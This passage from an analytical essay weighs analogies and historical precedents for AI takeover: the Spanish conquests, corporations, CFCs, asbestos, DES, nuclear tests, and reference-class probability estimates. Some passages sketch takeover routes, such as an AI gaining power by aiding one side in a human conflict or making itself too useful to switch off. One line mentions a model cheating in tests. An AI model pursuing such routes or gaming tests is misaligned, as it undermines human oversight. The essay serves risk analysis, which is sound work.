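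Both comparisons are mostly about whether an AI system would try to take over, not whether it would succeed. They also illustrate a wider danger: a vivid analogy can sound like a model of how AI systems work. A chimpanzee has a familiar temperament, a known strength and a predictable childhood, and listeners may unconsciously attribute all of these to an AI system even if the speaker intended only one narrow point. Critics who object to analogies for these reasons prefer direct arguments about how AI systems work and what developers do to them.

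Everyone who discusses systems that do not exist yet reasons by comparison, including critics of analogies. For example, a critic might argue that future AI systems will be helpful and well integrated into society because current ones are. That argument uses current systems as the source and future ones as the target. But some comparisons are stronger than others. Today's language models have a more specific known connection with next year's than lion cubs do, since the same companies will probably build both generations of models by similar methods, and people can check each year whether the trend has continued.

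Analogies can quickly show people where they disagree. Suppose one person compares an AI system to a chimpanzee and another compares it to a golden retriever. The animals behave differently partly because people have bred dogs for friendliness over thousands of years. AI developers also select for friendly behaviour, which supports the comparison with the dog, but they can select only for behaviour they can observe, so the system might still turn out to be more like the chimpanzee. The two people can now discuss how well developers' tests reveal what a system will do later. It helps if each person also gives the best rival to their own analogy and says why they think theirs is closer.

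People have compared AI to so many things that almost anyone can find an analogy that supports what they already believe. Matthijs Maas's Institute for Law & AI review, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a forklift for the mind, a pollutant and the new electricity. It groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has.

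Maas is interested in analogies because they affect policy. In a 2011 study he cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing. Those who read a description of it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health, though a smaller majority still preferred law and order. Maas also describes a copyright dispute in which artists sued the makers of image generators and called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Their opponents denied that the models store copies and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. These competing analogies made the disputed technical fact easy to see.

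Maas suggests that in some sense an analogy cannot be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for a purpose. This seems right when an analogy only illustrates something, but an argument from analogy can have a false conclusion, as when physicists inferred that light waves travel through an ether.

### The Spanish conquests as a precedent

The most detailed historical analogy for AI takeover is the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had no godlike power that made them stronger than the rest of the world combined. He is answering some people's assumption that an AI system would need such power to take over, because it would start in a laboratory with hardly any resources. He gives the history in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, where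 he also warns that he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage, but the inhabitants rebelled and he had to fight his way out with heavy losses. By the time he returned for the final assault in May 1521, smallpox had swept through the country. He then had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army or less.

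Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168 soldiers, when he arrived in Inca territory in 1532, at the end of a civil war and during a devastating epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him prisoner. The Spaniards then governed through the captive emperor and later through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

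The analogy supports fears about AI only if the conquistadors won partly because of something they share with a capable AI system. Kokotajlo thinks Spanish weapons and armour helped but doubts that they were enough. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. Those warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico, though they would have known the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had experience of invading places and the people they invaded had no experience of dealing with them.

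Spanish cunning is the part of the explanation that best fits an AI system, but the historical evidence for it is doubtful. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that the historian Matthew Restall regards its triumph as a myth. The Aztecs were skilled diplomats themselves, and Restall attributes their defeat to disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. Publishers Weekly, reviewing Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, adds that the conquistadors' local allies vastly outnumbered them, so the conquest was in many ways a civil war between native peoples with their own aims.

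Many readers of Kokotajlo's post told him that he had underestimated the role of disease. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war. Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this after reading three history books. His best evidence is a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, but he wanted ports rather than empires, and he had better ships. His success suggests that small European forces could win battles without an epidemic, but it doesn't show whether Cortés or Pizarro could have conquered an empire without one.

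The main likenesses and differences do not all point the same way:

| | The conquistadors | An AI system attempting a takeover | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible allies | Many cities resented Aztec rule | Rival governments and companies might want its help | Strengthens it |
| What they could offer | Steel, horses and cannons | Software, research and advice | Strengthens it, if rivals have nothing as good |
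| Numbers | Few reinforcements, which came by sea | Could run as many copies | Strengthens it |
| Disease | Killed vast numbers of local people and far fewer Spaniards | No equivalent, unless something else weakens people first | Weakens it |
| Bodies | Could fight, and seize an emperor in person | Would need people or machines to do this | Weakens it |
| What opponents knew | At first, almost nothing about Spain | Developers can test the system and monitor it | Weakens it |
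| Supplies | Took food and treasure as they went | Needs electricity and computers that other people own | Weakens it |

The ability of AIs to run many copies of themselves is a difference that strengthens the analogy, because Cortés would have found conquest easier if he could have copied his soldiers.

Under Hesse's requirements, the analogy has some observable likenesses, such as a small party with better equipment, though a future AI system offers little to observe. It partly meets the causal requirement. Local allies clearly helped cause the Spanish victories, and an AI system might find allies too, but it is much less clear that superior cunning was a cause. Whether the analogy meets the third requirement depends on the role of disease. If the conquests would have failed without it, an AI system with no comparable help lacks something essential. If disease only made them quicker, the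 analogy still holds. Historians have not settled this, so by Hesse's requirements the conquests give some reason to take seriously the idea that a small party can win through alliances, but very little reason to think that one can win by being cleverer.

Kokotajlo's talk provides the explicit connection that Bartha's model requires. He describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which a party persuades people to obey it. The party can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals may join it. This process doesn't require a body. In the written version, Kokotajlo suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers would then turn out to be in charge.

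The connection also has to hold after the victory. The Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and came to dominate the whole region, partly because they carried their own weapons and ships kept bringing reinforcements. Allies who came to regret helping an AI system might own the building it ran in, and could cut off its power unless it had already secured another supply or made itself too useful to lose. This may well be a critical difference, so under Bartha's model the analogy makes it plausible that an AI system could gain power by helping one side in a human dispute, but gives much weaker support to the idea that it could keep that power against everyone's wishes.

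The scale of the conquests is also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo was struck that the conquistadors beat empires about ten thousand times larger than their own forces. A commenter on the talk suggested that this ratio is misleading, because success may spread like an epidemic. Once a party has enough of an advantage to keep growing, how much it conquers depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed. Another commenter pointed out that something usually stops the growth. By his estimate, large premodern empires tended to reach about 60 million people, and the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. An AI system might avoid the slow messengers and quarrelling heirs that broke up such empires, but the conquests aren't evidence that it would.

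Norton would presumably tell both sides to stop arguing about Cortés. It would be more useful to find out whether competing governments would accept help from an AI system they could not fully control, and how easily they could do without it later. Studies of how armies and ministries adopt software could provide some answers.

The conquests refute the assumption that a party needs to be stronger than everyone else combined before it starts a takeover. This is true however much disease contributed, because the assumption made no exception for epidemics. A sceptic can add that exception, but then has to explain why nothing else could leave people as divided or weak as the epidemics did.

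### Ordinary tools and corporations

Sceptics have favourite analogies too. One is that AI is a tool, like a toaster or Google Maps, and that no tool has ever escaped its owners and taken over. The premise is true, and there is a clear reason for it. Engineers decide what a toaster will do and build it to do only that, so it has no way of pursuing anything its owner doesn't want.

The analogy fails at this point under both Hesse's and Bartha's criteria. Developers train a modern AI model and then test it to find out what it does, whereas programmers wrote out much of Google Maps' behaviour line by line. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly found ways to cheat, which shows that the result of training can differ from what people wanted. A toaster stays harmless because its designers determine what it does, so this difference is critical. Sceptics would have a better analogy if they argued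 that AI systems, like tools, need power and repairs, and that people can usually get by without any particular one. These features help to keep people in control of their tools, and how far they will apply to AI depends on how much people come to rely on it.

Corporations make a stronger comparison. A large company can do things that no individual could, and it may pursue goals that few of its employees share. Cotra has used this comparison to understand AI systems whose goals differ from people's. A sceptic can use the same comparison to cast doubt on AI takeover, since powerful corporations have existed for centuries and people still govern them.

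The British East India Company, a private trading company, is an exception to the premise. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal after persuading the commander of his army to change sides, and it went on to govern much of India until the British state took over in 1858. This further supports Kokotajlo's view that a small party can win by exploiting local divisions. It also supports the sceptic, because a stronger institution eventually brought the company under control.

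To apply Bartha's model, we need to know why modern corporations have not taken over. One reason is that they compete with each other and that governments have courts and armies. These checks could also restrain AI systems, provided that no single system gets far ahead of the rest. The other reason is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a company can make decisions only as fast as its staff can discuss them. An AI system that could do the work by itself would have none of these limits. The comparison with corporations is reasonably good evidence that people can restrain AI systems as long as those systems need large numbers of people to carry out their plans, but it gets weaker with each job that no longer needs a person.

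## What past unforeseen harms can and cannot show

The conquistadors meant to conquer. Most of the disasters that people mention in arguments about AI were accidents, in which a useful product did damage that its makers had not expected. The argument from these accidents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts have repeatedly missed serious harms from new technologies.
2. The people who assess AI today are not much better at foreseeing harm.
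3. So it is only weak reassurance that nobody can name a route by which AI could take over.

The argument from past unforeseen harms has the same modest conclusion as the argument from greater capability, but it is based on history. People who cite past disasters often want listeners to draw the stronger conclusion that a takeover is likely.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made an argument of the same form about science in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory after rejecting its rivals, but they can reject only the rivals they have thought of. Stanford found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists adopted. In one of his examples, Charles Darwin explained heredity by supposing that every part of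 the body sends out tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material.

Stanford infers from such cases that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of. He calls this the New Induction. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes his explanation that human minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" the possibilities. If he is right, the same limitation would presumably affect people who try to list dangers.

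The main objection is that past failures are evidence about today's scientists only if today's scientists resemble the ones who failed. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith both argued in 2008 that Stanford's examples do not establish that science still misses relevant alternatives. Thousands of biologists with modern instruments might well think of something that one Victorian naturalist missed. Stanford has replied that peer review and large grants may make modern scientists more cautious, and so worse at thinking of radical alternatives. A similar dispute is possible about AI. Far more people are looking for dangers in AI than looked for dangers in refrigerants, but many of them read the same papers and worry about the same things.

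Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, argues that the induction also counts against the people who use it. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their own views, so there are probably unknown objections to Stanford's view as well. Likewise, if experts tend to overlook ways for things to go wrong, they probably also overlook obstacles and defences, so someone who expects unforeseen routes to AI takeover should also expect unforeseen reasons why it would fail.

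*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that nobody has said precisely which missed alternatives count as relevant. Deciding which harms count as unforeseen is just as hard. A harm may surprise most experts even though someone described it years earlier in a report few people read.

### Four harms and when people knew about them

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first volume, explains that the contributors had to say when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. These are good questions to ask about any harm that somebody calls unforeseen.

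Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors made a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers soon put CFCs in refrigerators, and later in air conditioners and spray cans.

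For about forty years, hardly anyone asked where the gas went when it escaped. In 1971 and 1972 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument sensitive enough to detect it, found it in the air on a voyage to Antarctica. He wrote that it posed "no conceivable hazard". In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published one. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light:

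Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists then studied the problem intensively for a decade, and by 1984 the US National Research Council expected CFCs to destroy only 2 to 4% of the world's ozone in the long run. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The forecasters had allowed for reactions between gases, but not for reactions on ice particles in polar clouds. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production.

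Large-scale asbestos mining began in Quebec in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that the dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten men who had worked together in an asbestos factory. The patient died soon afterwards. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and Britain introduced rules on factory dust the following year. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

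From the late 1940s, doctors gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A large trial in Chicago showed in 1953 that the drug did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston investigated eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer and found that seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group. Later that year, the US Food and Drug Administration advised doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. DES is one of the case studies in the 2001 volume.

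On 1 March 1954, in a single test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, when the planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep spies out rather than to protect health.

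*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about particle colliders, gives the usual explanation for the miscalculation. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which the designers expected to provide fuel for fusion. Most of the rest was lithium-7, and they left its reactions out of their calculation. But when neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced more neutrons and more fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to the lithium. The explanation is plausible, but the National Security Archive says the exact reason for the miscalculation is still classified.

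Ord and colleagues' work on flawed safety arguments helps to locate this mistake. Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into a theory (T), a model that applies the theory to the case (M), and calculations (C). The probability that all three are good enough is

P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The bomb designers' model omitted something, so they could have been wrong even with good nuclear theory and perfect arithmetic, and rechecking their sums would not have helped. *The Black Hole Case* adds that a later test in the same series produced 11 megatons, about triple the prediction, for the same reason. The two tests therefore should not be counted as separate failures of foresight.

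### Unforeseen and unheeded harms

The argument about AI needs cases in which experts could not see the harm coming, so only part of this history supports it. For the three products, one can separate the years of ignorance from the years in which people had a warning and did too little:

| | Widespread use began | First credible warning | Main restriction | Years of use before the warning | Years from warning to restriction |
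|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | about 1931 | 1974 | 1987 | about 43 | 13 |
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1999 | 19 | 101 |
| DES | about 1947 | 1971 | 1971 | about 24 | less than 1 |

The figures for DES depend on what counts as a warning. In the late 1930s, researchers found that DES caused cancer in mice and that similar hormones disturbed the sexual development of unborn rats. If those experiments were a credible warning, it came before people began using the drug in pregnancy, and all 24 years belong in the last column. A doctor in 1950 could reasonably have doubted that a result in rats applied to women. Prescribing the drug was harder to justify after a trial found that it did no good.

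For most of the history of asbestos, people ignored warnings about its dangers. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes delays in acting on such warnings partly to businesses that stood to lose money and partly to scientists who wanted very strong evidence before accepting that something caused harm. Asbestos therefore supports a different argument, that people may fail to act on a danger even after being warned about it.

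That argument may fit AI better than the one about unforeseen harm. People have warned for decades that machines might take control, so if it happened, only the way it happened could be a surprise. But the asbestos case doesn't show that the warnings about AI are right, because a warning isn't more likely to be true when people ignore it. Lucy Deane could also point to sick workers and examine the dust under a microscope. Warnings of an AI takeover can't draw on that kind of evidence, because no takeover has happened.

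The best support for the argument comes from surprises that occurred after people knew about a danger. In 1960, when specialists already knew that asbestos damaged the lungs, doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos and had only lived near the mines. The Antarctic ozone hole is stronger evidence. By 1984 many capable scientists had spent ten years studying what CFCs might do to the ozone layer, and they had still missed the largest effect. The failure to notice the danger before 1974 is less surprising, because scientists had studied other threats to the ozone layer, such as exhaust from supersonic aircraft, but hardly anyone had asked about CFCs.

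### Harms that people feared and that never came

Experts have also taken seriously some dangers that turned out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators had acted on such fears. Of 88 cases that someone had described as needless health or environmental regulation, they accepted only four: an American vaccination programme against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize because of a plant disease.

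A case qualified only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and there is now "high confidence", which Hansen and Tickner define as 67 to 95%, that the activity did not pose it. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the others failed to qualify because regulators had never acted, because the activity was dangerous in some other way, or because the dispute was really about which of two risks to accept.

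These tests are sensible for a study of overregulation, but the four cases that pass them are a poor count of false fears. The four exclude the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. They also exclude the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. A fear also has to be disproved before it counts as false, so one that looks groundless but is hard to test stays in the undecided group.

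Most of the 88 cases in the review came from a handful of authors who were looking for examples of regulation gone wrong. The review shows that many of their examples were bad ones. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the cases were not a sample of warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. They may be right, but they did not count the missed dangers, and the case studies in the first volume were all missed dangers because the editors had chosen them for that reason. The editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none that they thought suitable.

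The swine flu case is especially relevant because officials who raised the alarm were reasoning from past disasters. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, with another epidemic due in about 1977. Hansen and Tickner report that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated and some died as a result of the programme.

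The claim that new strains always cause epidemics was probably based on a biased sample. Before 1976, a new strain that infected a few soldiers and then died out would usually have gone unnoticed, so scientists knew mainly about strains that had spread.

One alarming fear of the last century that proved false concerned the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on its theory, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the whole atmosphere would burn. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes a description of this outcome as "the ultimate catastrophe", worse than a Nazi victory.

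In 1946, a year after the first test, three of the project's scientists wrote a report giving the reasons for rejecting it. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. For the fire to spread, the gains had to exceed the losses. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react nearly every time they collided with enough energy, and that all the energy released would stay where it could heat the air. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the highest temperatures the margin was only a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air that far. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

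Later work has made the conclusion much more secure. In 1979 physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the sea would require both a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the sea contains.

Early in 1946, before an underwater nuclear test at Bikini, Percy Bridgman worried that the explosion might ignite the sea. Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in physics that year, admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, but wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what happens in new territory. The test did not ignite the sea, but eight years later, at the same atoll, the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force. Bridgman's general remark was true, but it gave him no way to judge whether the sea would ignite.

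### Counting only the hits

People are more likely to remember and write about a disastrous product than a refrigerant that safely cooled food for fifty years. Suppose that companies introduce 1,000 new products, and 20 of them cause serious harm that nobody foresaw. If a historian writes about 15 of those 20 and one harmless product, 94% of the products in the book will be disasters, compared with 2% of all the products introduced. The book can be accurate about each product and still exaggerate how common disasters are, and adding more disasters would make the bias worse.

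Experts also seem less competent than they are, because when they foresee a harm and prevent it, people have little to remember. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until she had better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. If every country had refused it, few people would have heard of thalidomide or Kelsey.

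Lists of past unforeseen harms can also understate how common such harms are, because they leave out harms that nobody has yet discovered. A list made in 1970 would have omitted the effect of CFCs on ozone. So it's hard to say whether the familiar list overstates or understates the rate of unforeseen harm, and either way we can't estimate the rate from it.

To judge how reassuring it is that experts have found no danger, we need to know how good they are at finding dangers that exist. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 products have a serious hidden harm, and that experts examine them all and never raise a false alarm:

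| Share of the harmful products that experts catch | Harmful products they miss | Products they pass as safe | Chance that a product they pass is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 975 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 45 | 995 | 4.5% |
| 0% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

If good experts look for a harm and find nothing, the chance of harm falls to about a tenth of what it was. The same result from poor experts hardly changes it, and even the worst experts in the table leave it at 5%, where it started. Showing that a search was poor therefore takes away reassurance that people thought they had, but it does not make the harm more likely than it was before anyone searched.

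### From refrigerants to takeover

All four harms were side effects, so it was a matter of luck whether they did damage in a place that experts had overlooked, as CFCs did in the ozone layer. An AI system that was trying to take over would look for such places, so an incomplete list of dangers would be more of a problem than it was with refrigerants or drugs.

A side effect can cause harm without overcoming human opposition. Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone whether or not people object, and CFCs had no means of resisting when governments decided to stop their production. A takeover would have to succeed against people who were trying to prevent it, and then keep succeeding. The historical cases show that experts can overlook a way of causing harm, but they are not evidence that something could keep causing harm after people had discovered it and set out to stop it.

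The three products also did their damage slowly, which is partly why experts missed it. Asbestos can take forty years to cause cancer, and the daughters of women who took DES fell ill in their teens or early twenties. By then few people would think to connect the illness with its cause. People would notice a sudden, open takeover attempt at once, so the comparison better fits a gradual takeover, in which each step may look harmless. Unlike the products, Castle Bravo was sudden, but the explosion was over before anyone could have responded, and it had no way of spreading.

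The most important difference between these past harms and an AI takeover is that humanity could recover from the harms. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about the 2060s. Many victims of asbestos and DES died, and fallout left some of the Marshall Islands uninhabitable for years, so not everyone recovered. But people kept control of the laboratories that traced the harm, the courts that heard the victims and the governments that banned the product. No unforeseen side effect has ever taken those institutions away from all of humanity, so the list of past harms that people use to warn about AI takeover contains no example of one. That is not very comforting, because nobody would be free to compile the list after such a loss.

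Despite these differences, the past cases show that lists of possible harms are incomplete, even when capable people have worked on them for years. The claim that "there is no known mechanism" is therefore only as strong as the search behind it, which depends partly on what the searchers looked for. Midgley and his colleagues correctly tested CFCs for fire and poisoning, the two known dangers of refrigerants, but those tests could not show what CFCs would do in the stratosphere. Similarly, RAND's researchers searched for ways to cause extinction, not for ways to gain control.

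The historical cases do not support the conclusion that a takeover is likely. That would require some reason to think that a route to takeover exists and that an AI system could follow it to the end despite opposition. Cases involving refrigerants, drugs and bombs can't provide that reason, however many there are. They also can't show that a takeover is unlikely.

A sceptic who wants the lack of a known route to takeover to count for more could try to imitate the physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their result was reassuring because they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure and still found that the fire would go out. The sceptic would likewise assume that an AI system can deceive its testers, copy itself and hire whomever it needs, and then ask whether people could still take back control. The margin of safety would be much harder to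 calculate, because the physicists had equations for how fast hot air loses energy and there are none for how fast people notice that they are losing control. The sceptic would have to rely instead on drills and on experience with earlier systems.

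## Whether precedents yield a probability of takeover

Turning precedents into a probability requires choosing a set of past cases, called a reference class, and counting how often the outcome occurred in it. That frequency is the base rate. Car insurers do this when they estimate a new customer's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They can disagree about which drivers count as similar, but they have many drivers to choose from, and the estimate doesn't change much with the choice.

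With advanced AI, the answer changes enormously. One natural place to look for precedents is the arrival of species that were more intelligent than the animals around them. The economist Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), starts from an estimate that about half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, went extinct soon after people arrived. He then works out the average for two wider classes to which humans also belong:

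| Reference class | Species in the class | Average share of megafauna species lost per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 50% |
| Great apes | 8 | 6.25% |
| Primates | 450 | 0.11% |

As far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the arrival of the other apes and primates had not caused any extinctions, so he divided the human figure by the number of species. All three rates are based on the same extinctions, but they differ by a factor of up to 450, depending on whether other apes or other primates count as precedents for superhuman AI.

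Estimating the probability of an AI takeover from precedents runs into the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. Cases in a narrow class are more like the event being predicted, but here the narrowest class contains only one case, while the widest contains hundreds, most of them barely relevant.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff repeated the exercise with five other kinds of precedent. For each, he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of people's resources that AI might come to control, or both. These are his ranges for the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

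| Kind of precedent | Extinction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 to 67% | near 0 to 50% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | not estimated |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 1.3% to 17.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
| Serious defects in products | near 0 to 58.5% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 4.7% to 50% |

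He concluded that a reasonable prior (an estimate to start from before considering more specific arguments) was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and between 5% and 60% for AI control over the resources people now have.

To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to intelligent species, less to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. He then calculated both an ordinary average and a geometric mean. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, their ordinary average is about 5%, because the larger figure dominates it, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. His ordinary average for extinction was about 4% and his geometric mean about 0.03%, so the choice of average alone changed the result by a factor of more than a hundred.

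The way he counted cases mattered too. For inventions that people might once have feared would end humanity, he started from an even chance of extinction and lowered it as harmless inventions accumulated. After n of them, the estimate is

1 / (2 + 2n).

His results imply that he got 5% by counting about nine categories of threatening invention, and 0.6% by counting about 80 separate inventions. Moving from one figure to the other requires no new evidence about the past. Humanity's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each of the nine categories had had a 20% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have had about a 13% chance of surviving them all.

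Freitas-Groff's range of 5% to 60% is for AI control in his sense, which is different from takeover and which he accepts might even benefit people. The range draws partly on how much of the economy governments spend and how much work machines could do. A bank that automates its payments relies on software for more of its business, but it can still change the software. He expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to fall between his two ranges, so it could be almost anything from 1 in 10,000 to 60%.

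He calls the exercise rough and recommends it only as a starting point. Critics call such exercises "reference class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones they have to rely on to reach a high or low figure. Seeing this may be the exercise's most useful result. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, while a very low estimate may be based on asteroids.

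### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that any such probability is reliable enough for governments to act on. They think forecasters can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement.

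Induction needs a suitable reference class of past events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no class is ever simply the correct one. The difficulty of choosing one is slight for coin tosses, manageable for car accidents and greater for political events such as a Greek exit from the eurozone, which people were discussing in 2015. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that such an exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difficulty is overwhelming for AI, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

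Deduction needs a reliable theory, which astronomers have for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large impact should occur. Physics helps them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation from AI accidents to the death of everyone on Earth, but he put little trust in it. He had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and the method gave a higher chance of extinction in a single year than from all AI companies since 1982. Even with more data, the method would be doubtful for takeover. A large asteroid is a bigger version of a small one, but a takeover differs in kind from a fatal software fault because it has to overcome people's resistance.

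That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

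Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The organisers later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

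Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters in the tournament gave and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They conclude that these probabilities are guesses. In a 2026 reissue of the essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say newer estimates are no more rigorous. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert surveys.

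### Whether a good record helps

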